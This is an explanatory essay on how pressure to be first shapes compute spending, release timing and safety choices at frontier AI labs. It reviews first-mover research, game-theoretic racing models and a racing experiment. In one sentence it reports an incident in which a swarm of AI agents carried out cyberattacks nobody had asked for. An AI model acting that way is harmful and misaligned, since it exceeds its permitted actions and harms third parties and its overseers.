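# How the pressure to be first shapes computing power, research deadlines and safety decisions in AI development

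## What first-mover pressure is and why labs believe they must be first

Frontier labs are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train and run models. Training starts with pretraining, usually the biggest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Later stages train it to follow instructions and finish tasks. Most frontier labs publish a safety framework, a policy that states which risks the lab measures and what it will do at each level of risk.

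AI labs have choices about timing. A lab can order chips before it has customers to use them, begin a pretraining run this month or next spring, and give testers two weeks with a finished model or ten. First-mover pressure is the push to act sooner than one otherwise would, out of a belief that being first matters greatly. First-mover advantage is the actual gain from being first. The strategy scholar Marvin Lieberman (2010), in *first mover advantage*, defines it as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. Because the pressure comes from the belief, it can be strong even where the advantage is weak.

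"First" also has several meanings. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) distinguish between being first to create a technology, first to sell a product and first to build up the market, and expect different results from each. An AI lab can likewise be first to train a model with a particular ability, first to release it, or first to automate its own research.

### Three beliefs behind the hurry

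The oldest of the beliefs is the commercial one that the first firm takes the market. Business schools taught this in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the slogan was "Get there first to win", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Surveys seemed to support it. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*, the marketing scholars Gerard Tellis and Peter Golder cite surveys in which pioneers held about 30% of their markets, early followers 19% and late entrants 13%. Some writers even advised firms to announce products early to claim the pioneer's place.

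Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has reasoned similarly about the consequences of being late with data centres. The size of the potential reward also matters. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares to the public, was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. One per cent of that is $300 billion, so anyone who believes the figure can justify spending very large sums to improve their odds slightly.

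A second belief is that being first brings power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Vladimir Putin made a similar claim in 2017, saying that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", according to *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a more guarded version of this belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

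A lead can become permanent only if something stops the others from catching up. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human direction. A lab whose models speed up its own research could pull further ahead with each generation. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

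Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument thin. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. The paper also questions how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also count, and why the leading country would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. Nobody has yet tested the belief that a lead in AI brings military domination as scholars have tested the belief in a commercial first-mover advantage, and it may be impossible to test in advance.

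The last belief, held only by people who worry about AI, is that the most careful developer must lead so that a careless one does not. It can motivate people who would not be tempted by money or national power. Someone who used to hold this belief has given the fullest account of how it works.

### Zarkesh's letter and the "race to the top"

Shaya Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter dated 26 November 2026. Zarkesh (2026) thinks the company's founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if people who understood AI's risks built it. For people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". They then have a moral as well as a commercial reason to oppose any safety commitment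 that would cause the lab to lose its position.

Zarkesh traces the effect through changes in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more capable). It later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later still, he writes, it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also notes that Anthropic dropped its safety framework's commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

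A lab's belief that it must be first also depends on a low opinion of its rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would lead otherwise, so the more charitably it views its competitors, the weaker its reason to hurry. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to stay pessimistic about them, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He says individuals feel the same pull, and that thinking better of other people's work meant feeling worse about his own.

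He is well placed to describe motives, though less so particular decisions, and some of his own evidence counts against his argument. He credits Anthropic with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and a company that would never risk its position would not do these things. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, citing Business Insider, that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

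Within days of the letter, Amodei explained the company's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". The idea is to prove that a lab can behave responsibly and to let market-like forces spread the habit. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI" before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. For example, when a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

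That mechanism does not obviously require being first. Amodei says that it also works from behind, though a leading company pulls others upward with more force, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which draws other labs into both races, when it could have set its example from second place. Amodei's clarification of the phrase does not remove the pressure to be first, because he still thinks that his strategy works best from the front.

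In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley used illustrative numbers to show why a lab might keep racing. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when your lab builds it quickly, but 60% when anyone else in the race does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

This calculation leaves out two things. First, a lab that enters the race may not win it, so a lab with a one-in-three chance of leading gains only a third of the 20 points, or just under 7. Second, its entry may speed up everybody else. If the harm from that extra speed exceeds the expected gain, the lab makes things worse by taking part, even if it really is the most careful. The result also depends heavily on the estimate for the rivals. If their figure is 75% instead of 60%, the expected gain drops below 2 points. It therefore matters a lot whether Zarkesh is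 right about the incentive to think badly of competitors.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) raises a moral objection that no choice of numbers settles. So8res claims no confident answer on whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than the competition, but argues that anyone who takes on that job also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary.

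### Does arriving first pay?

The commercial belief is the one scholars have examined. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identified three sources of advantage in the research of the time. A pioneer can lead in technology because its costs fall with experience or because it wins a patent race. It can take scarce assets before anyone else. Its customers may also face costs if they switch to a later brand. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, where a product gains value as more people use it.

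Followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until it has found out what customers want and which technical approach works. A change in technology can give them a new way into the market, while the pioneer may be slow to adapt because it has invested in the old technology and is used to working with it.

Frontier AI fits this list awkwardly. Technical leads are hard to keep when progress is rapid because, as Lieberman notes, rivals have more chances to leapfrog. Know-how also leaks through publications and staff who change jobs, and Zarkesh adds distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Compute is the obvious scarce asset, and a lab that books chips early may leave fewer for others, but Lieberman's general finding is that seizing resources first seldom gives a large advantage in practice. Switching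 costs and network effects are harder to judge. A business that has built its software around one lab's model must spend something to switch, though perhaps not much if a rival's model takes the same instructions.

The surveys behind the old view that pioneers usually win covered only firms that still existed. They also relied on firms' descriptions of themselves, and in the best-known database 52% claimed to be pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories using 450 articles and 125 books, written as close to the time of the events as they could find. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted a firm as having failed when sales under its original brand name ended. For 36 of the categories, they could compare the pioneer with the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when the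 market began to grow.

| | Pioneers in surveys | Pioneers in written records | Early leaders in written records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | failures left out | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still market leader | almost half | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in categories that began after the Second World War. Their 28% share is so close to the surveys' figure for pioneers that Golder and Tellis suspected the surveys had mixed up the two groups. Success added to the confusion, because people remember Pampers, which arrived in 1961, and forget Chux, which had been selling disposable diapers since 1950. The early leaders were all willing to commit large resources once they saw the opportunity.

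The choice of categories behind these figures was probably not unfair to pioneers, since two of the three samples leaned towards successful ones. A bigger problem is that the figures depend on how each market is defined. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying, when it pioneered copying on plain paper. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection, arguing that if a market can be defined as narrowly as you like, every leader is the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the theory.

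Their study also measures market share, not profit. A pioneer that failed may have earned a good return before it failed, and a small chance of dominating a huge market can justify a large investment. Lieberman and Montgomery report a study by William Boulding and Markus Christen in which pioneers were more profitable for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Other work finds advantages in market share. In money market funds, a business that is easy to enter, first movers averaged 29.2% of the market and second movers 19.2%. The advantage exists in many markets, but it fades, and firms cannot count on it.

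Technological change seems to be especially hard on pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2016 study of European mobile networks in which the pioneers of 2G lost their lead in both market share and profit when 3G arrived. AI labs replace their models far more often than mobile networks change generations. In Karpf's view, Anthropic, founded years after OpenAI, is "currently winning that AI race". This fits the idea that later entrants can overtake pioneers, but it is only one case, and the race is not over.

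Samsung's memory chip business is a serious counterexample, though, and the one most like AI. Samsung led several generations of chips in a row because each time it earned high profits before rivals arrived and spent them on being first to the next generation. Recursive self-improvement would work similarly, with research ability taking the place of profit. If a lead in one generation of models does make the next lead larger, the record of diapers and frozen dinners is a poor guide to AI.

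### Short leads and the talk of a race

Leads in AI are short. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why a six-week training delay counted as a sacrifice. In Golder and Tellis's data, even the post-war gap between pioneer and early leader was five years, so their results are weak evidence of how much a lead of a few months helps.

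Short leads are evidence against a large first-mover advantage, because they suggest that nobody has yet turned being first into a lasting lead. But the pressure to be first can still be strongest when leads are short, because a lab can then lose its place through a single late decision. A company five years ahead of its rivals could spend six months on extra testing and still be first, but a company two months ahead could not.

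Some critics think that talk of a race helps to create one. A government that hears its rivals describe a winner-takes-all contest has reason to speed up, and the rivals can then cite its haste as proof that they were right. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treat the race narrative as a danger in addition to an actual race. The risks they consider include cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and they look for other ways to frame AI development that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* similarly criticises the phrase "AI arms race" as a mistaken view that creates new risks. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's hawkish view of China and of its competitors has already hampered cooperation at home and abroad.

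The reply is that the rivals are real and close behind, whatever anyone calls the situation. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh themselves say that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, such as labs competing for scarce research talent and China announcing its ambition to lead. People who want a much slower pace also accept this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating with China, partly because he thinks the American lead is nowhere near long enough for the many years of slowdown needed.

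There is agreement, then, that the competitors are close. Rhetoric mainly affects how much people think the loser will lose and what they think the rival intends. Both are much harder to check than a gap in model quality, and they are also the questions on which a lab or government has most to gain from believing the worst, since the worst case justifies what it already wants to do.

### How to tell whether competition caused a decision

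Frontier labs would hurry to some extent even without rivals, because customers want better models now and investors want growth. A sense of mission can also make them hurry. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he feels the urgency of AI's medical promise personally. Showing that competition caused a lab to build early or test briefly therefore takes evidence, and three kinds are worth looking for.

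One kind of evidence for why a lab made a decision is the reason people gave at the time. Later accounts are less reliable because memory and success distort what people say about their motives and about who came first. In the 1960s, the business press called Howard Johnson's the pioneer of restaurant franchising, but someone asked decades later would probably say McDonald's. An email or meeting minutes from the week of a decision are therefore better evidence than an interview five years later. Even at the time, though, people choose which reasons to give based on their audience. A chief executive may blame competitors for a choice that investors wanted, or cite safety for a delay that had a technical cause.

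Timing can also be evidence of competitive pressure. If a lab brings a release forward two days after a rival announces one, competition is a likely reason, especially if the lab had already settled on a later date. But two labs can also respond to the same event. According to RogerDearnaley, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the autumn of 2026. Amodei's September essay gives a shared cause for what could look like one lab following the other. He describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and urges every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them.

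The strongest evidence of how competition affects a lab is a comparison with similar work that had no rival, but it is also the hardest to get. Early research on pioneering firms ran into this problem. Firms that go first tend to differ from firms that follow, so their results may reflect skill and money more than timing. In 2023, Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik proposed comparing a pioneer with what the same business would have looked like had it not gone first. A frontier lab would have to be compared with one that had the same customers, investors and ideals but no competitor close behind, and no such lab exists. The nearest substitutes are laboratory experiments, earlier technologies that some teams developed alone and others in a race, and projects inside an AI lab that no competitor is attempting. In the historical cases, the teams usually also differed in funding and urgency.

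## How a race changes the best choice: models and experiments

Economists can use a mathematical model to compare a lab that has rivals with one that does not. They specify what each competitor wants and what it gives up with each choice, calculate its best choice, and then repeat the calculation without the competition. The results are only as good as the assumptions, and in models of AI a few assumptions largely determine the results.

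### Why rivals can spend too much on one prize

The earliest models of this kind were about patents. One is in Glenn Loury's 1979 article *Market Structure and Innovation*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) list it among the early models in which each firm decides only once how much to invest.

Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, and a firm that spends $30 million on a laboratory has a 60% chance of making the invention. A firm working alone has an expected profit of $30 million. If a second firm builds the same laboratory, the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from 60% to 84%. The second laboratory therefore adds $24 million of expected value but costs $30 million, a net loss of $6 million.

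The second firm should build it anyway. It gets the patent whenever it alone succeeds, and half the time when both do, so its chance of getting the patent is 42% and its expected prize is $42 million. Of that, $24 million is new value. The other $18 million comes from the first firm, whose chance has fallen from 60% to 42%, an effect economists call business stealing. Each firm has made a sensible decision, but their combined expected profit has fallen from $30 million to $24 million.

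Racing is sometimes worth the money. If the same invention is worth $150 million to the public, the second laboratory costs $30 million and adds $36 million of public benefit. The worst result of a patent race is wasted money, but models of AI races add the possibility that speed itself is dangerous, including to people outside the race.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, there is a disaster.

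A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level, up to the maximum of 1, is

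winner's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

With an enmity of 0.5 and a small lead of 0.1, the winner's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, which would give it just under a 10% chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, the leader has a 20% chance of building a safe AI, which the second team values at 0.5, so staying behind is worth 0.1. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking.

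With a large lead of 0.4, the same formula gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster. At a lead of 0.5 or more, the winner takes no risks. Enmity matters as much as the lead. If it rises from 0.5 to 1 while the lead stays at 0.4, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. A lab that thinks badly of its competitors has high enmity, and Zarkesh says Anthropic has an incentive to think this way.

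Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Each of the n teams has the same chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it wins a little more often, but each win is more dangerous. The two effects balance at

safety = μ ÷ (enmity × n)

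where μ is the top of the range from which the model draws capabilities at random. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. Its safety level is then x ÷ (enmity × n − enmity + 1), so weak teams take risks that strong teams don't. Putting numbers into the formulas for the overall chance of disaster gives the following results.

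| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's strength, including their own. Each team must then choose one safety level for all circumstances, and it will not take much risk for the small chance that cutting precautions decides the race. When teams know each other's strength, the leader can see when the second-best team is close, and it drops its precautions to stay in front. A team that knows only its own strength gambles only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When skill matters a lot, it is rarer for every team to be weak than for the best two to be close, so full information is the most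 dangerous case. The exception is the bottom row, where skill counts for little and the teams mind losing less, and full information is safer than private knowledge.

Frontier labs are usually only months apart, so if the model applies to them at all, they are in the small-lead case. But real labs can see a rival slow down and respond, while the model's teams choose only once.

### When racing persists and when it does not

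In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and continually adjust their development speeds, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's AI goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and the risk can grow as the AI gets further ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

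The question is whether two such firms will pace themselves, meaning that they deliberately limit their speed so that safety work can keep up. It depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single number for how much the danger takes away from the value of racing. They find two limits:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible.
- Between that and (1 − g) × α, either racing or pacing can persist.
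- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing can persist and all-out racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so neither has a reason to want a slowdown. People outside the firms may well want one, since the firms in this model count only their own lost profits.

In the middle range, a firm's best choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. In one example the effective hazard is 0.9, and both firms would be better off if both paced. One firm has a slight lead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races now. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing. If the leader instead expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it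 does better by slowing down now, even though the danger and the technology are the same. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's concern that talk of a race helps to create one makes good sense in this range. Below the lower limit, the firms would race however anyone talked about it.

Faster safety research makes AI safer, and it makes pacing easier because it lowers both limits. A higher hazard and more patient firms also make pacing easier.

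Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new model hidden for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm can then break a tacit agreement to pace and build up a lead before its rival finds out, so in the middle range, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. More information helps these firms keep pacing, because each one's restraint depends on being able to catch the other cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, more information makes teams less safe, because it shows them when to gamble. Real labs watch each other for years and can change course, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit them better on this point.

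The modelled firms agree on how dangerous racing is, but real labs may not. A lab that estimates the effective hazard at 0.3 has no interest in pacing, even if its rival estimates it at 0.9 and is willing to slow down.

### How much faster? Gan's calibration

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. His model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability.

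Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they decided together. One is the hazard externality, the danger that one developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore doesn't count. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the business of all three, but each lab considers only its own when deciding whether to speed up.

The other is the contest for a prize, half of the industry's final value, which goes to a single winner. A head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. In Gan's baseline, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

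A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the danger by enough. For a racing lab, Gan shows that the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values money a month later), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value. With three labs, the first part is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The total is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, the required reduction is only the 0.25% discount rate, because nobody gains or loses a place by waiting and all of the damage counts. The labs would then accept many more months of delay.

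| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

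The 18 months and the 75% in the top row come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share, then fitted κ so that racing labs would choose exactly that share. The top row therefore contains no findings. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and they are not estimates of what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

The model adds the distance from that starting point to the other rows. This distance depends on another strong assumption, that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do with it. Over 69 months, compute therefore grows nearly 3,000-fold, which lets the labs complete the takeoff with 0.06% of it. A rule that strict would probably also reduce chip orders, making the takeoff even longer.

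While the race continues, more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe less than one might hope. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the racing labs would put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

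Unilateral restraint, or slowing down without assurance that rivals will do the same, also achieves less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction of 18 percentage points is 27% of what the common rule achieves, but it is still large for one company to bring about.

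In theory, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab would fully share the danger its research added. Gan accepts that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

In Gan's calculation, the share of the hurry that comes from the wish to be first depends on the order of the steps. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all of the danger from its own research, the chance drops to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

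The answer also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the hurry falls to 44%. Below about 12%, the labs would go faster than the assumed speed even if being first won them nothing, because they discount the future and ignore the danger to each other. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those surveys cover AI in general, and a takeoff at full speed should be riskier. Even so, someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous should attribute less of the hurry to first-mover pressure than someone who thinks it is extremely dangerous.

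### Releasing too early, or waiting for somebody else

Labs also have to decide when to release what they have built. *AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and decide later. A safe product earns a profit. An unsafe one causes an accident, and the firm pays for part of the damage. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market after the other enters, provided its product proves safe.

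An example with their formulas shows when the firms rush. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being unsafe, a safe one earns 1 in each period, and an accident costs the firm 2.5. Suppose also that a test would find any fault, that the two firms' products are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe, and that the second period counts as much as the first. Releasing a product untested loses an average of 0.05 in the first period (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.05). Two firms maximizing their joint profit would test first.

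Competing firms also consider their share of the later market. If the first mover keeps 70% of it, the gain from going first is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.14. This is more than the expected loss of 0.05, so each firm releases its product untested whatever the other does. If the first mover keeps 55%, the gain is only 0.035, too little to justify going first alone. But a firm that expects its rival to release early can join it and split both the market and the expected loss. The gain of 0.035 then exceeds the firm's half of the loss, 0.025. Both firms may therefore wait or both may rush, depending on what each expects of the other. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in this case to "fear of missing out". If the first mover keeps 53%, both firms wait.

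Firms are more likely to rush when their products are similar. If the products are either both safe or both unsafe, a firm with a safe product is sure to face a competitor later, which is when an early lead in market share is useful.

But competition can also make firms too slow. If testing is unreliable and the products are alike, the best way for a firm to test its product is to watch what happens to its rival's, so each firm would like the other to release first. One or both may then hold back even when they would earn more in total if both released. Lieberman and Montgomery described this follower's advantage in ordinary markets, and here it applies to accidents. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms rush when the product is fairly likely to be safe and wait for each other when it is riskier. When it is riskier still, no firm would release early, with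 or without competition.

The word "too" here refers to the firms' profits. When an accident would do great harm to society, it is usually best for everyone if neither firm releases early. The model also assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) have been available for anyone to download. Rivals may learn something from an accident with such a model, but too late to undo the damage.

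### When competition rewards safety

In most of these models, a careful lab attracts no extra customers. Real customers care whether a product works, which is the best argument against the idea that competition must make AI less safe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers who can see that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy another one. When customers can easily switch between rival products, firms may even spend more on safety than is efficient to win each other's customers.

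Trout's example from AI is hallucination, where a language model presents something false as fact. Unreliable models are hard to sell to banks, so a lab that fixed the problem would gain a large advantage over competitors. In cases like this, he expects fierce competition to produce a lot of safety work.

Trout does not expect the same for rare catastrophes. A lab cannot easily show customers that it has prevented something that has never happened, and many of the victims would not be its customers. Young companies that lose money are also more likely to go under by falling behind than by losing a lawsuit over a disaster. He cites studies, one of them about airlines, in which firms with low margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. He concludes that competition is driving a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk.

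Trout's direct evidence for this is weaker than his reasoning. He points to a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This suggests that too little safety research is done, but a monopoly might neglect it too. He reports that in pollution control, the nearest comparable field, an early study found more investment in concentrated industries, but later work contradicted it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and he recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

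The distinction is useful, though not sharp. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is both a bad product and a warning sign, so customers already pay for some of the work that might prevent a catastrophe. But competition can lead a lab to make its products more reliable every year while neglecting its worst risks. A good record on everyday failures is therefore weak evidence about how a lab handles rare ones.

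### An AI race with real players

The models assume that competitors work out their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Each could see the other's previous choice and position.

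Unsafe moves also paid more in the short run. Two safe players each earned 1 unit per round, and two unsafe players each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

Winners who had played unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings, while losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in half of the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

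In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe would get 59 units each. Under the rules that participants read, two who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. At the higher risks, both players did much better if both chose safe. But a player could win the whole prize with one unsafe move against an opponent who always chose safe, and at the 60% maximum that move carried a risk of less than 7%.

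The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected people to play safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% condition after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Players in that condition chose the unsafe option significantly more often, so people did not ignore the risk altogether.

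The results that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, which uses tests the researchers had not planned and is more likely to turn up patterns by chance. In the clearest result, players were more likely to choose unsafe in the round after a rival's unsafe move. For players who had just made a safe move themselves and were in an average position in the race, the coefficient in the fullest model is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing unsafe by about 1.8. This would raise such a player's chance from 50% to 65%.

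The size of the effect depends on the method. The odds ratio is about 2.3 in a simpler model without interactions between the factors, but about 1.3 in the type of model the researchers preregistered, where it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The preregistered model gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, so some of the larger estimates may reflect pairs that played unsafely throughout rather than one player responding to the other.

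The evidence that falling behind drove unsafe choices is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just moved safely, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe. This result is barely significant when the analysis includes the player's first move of the game (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The results better support a weaker claim, that position in the race sometimes mattered.

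### From two players to a handful of firms

The experiment gives some support to the idea that restraint depends on what the other side does. Many people in repeated games copy their opponent's last move, and Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the broad pattern of their results with a few simple strategies, two of which did this. If managers behave similarly, one lab's visible haste or care can spread to others.

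Several features of the game make it hard to draw further conclusions about AI labs. Players saw every unsafe choice their opponent made, whereas a lab sees its rival's launch dates but rarely learns which tests it skipped, so it has to respond based on a guess. With only two players, a response also affected only the opponent who provoked it. Among five or six labs, a company that speeds up in response to one reckless competitor puts the same pressure on the careful ones. Participants also had two minutes to decide alone, while labs have boards, employees and regulators who can object.

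The game also gave all 100 units to a player with a lead of just half a step, whereas pioneers in ordinary markets often end up with a modest share. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game did not test whether people would be more careful if their choices could cost a stranger money.

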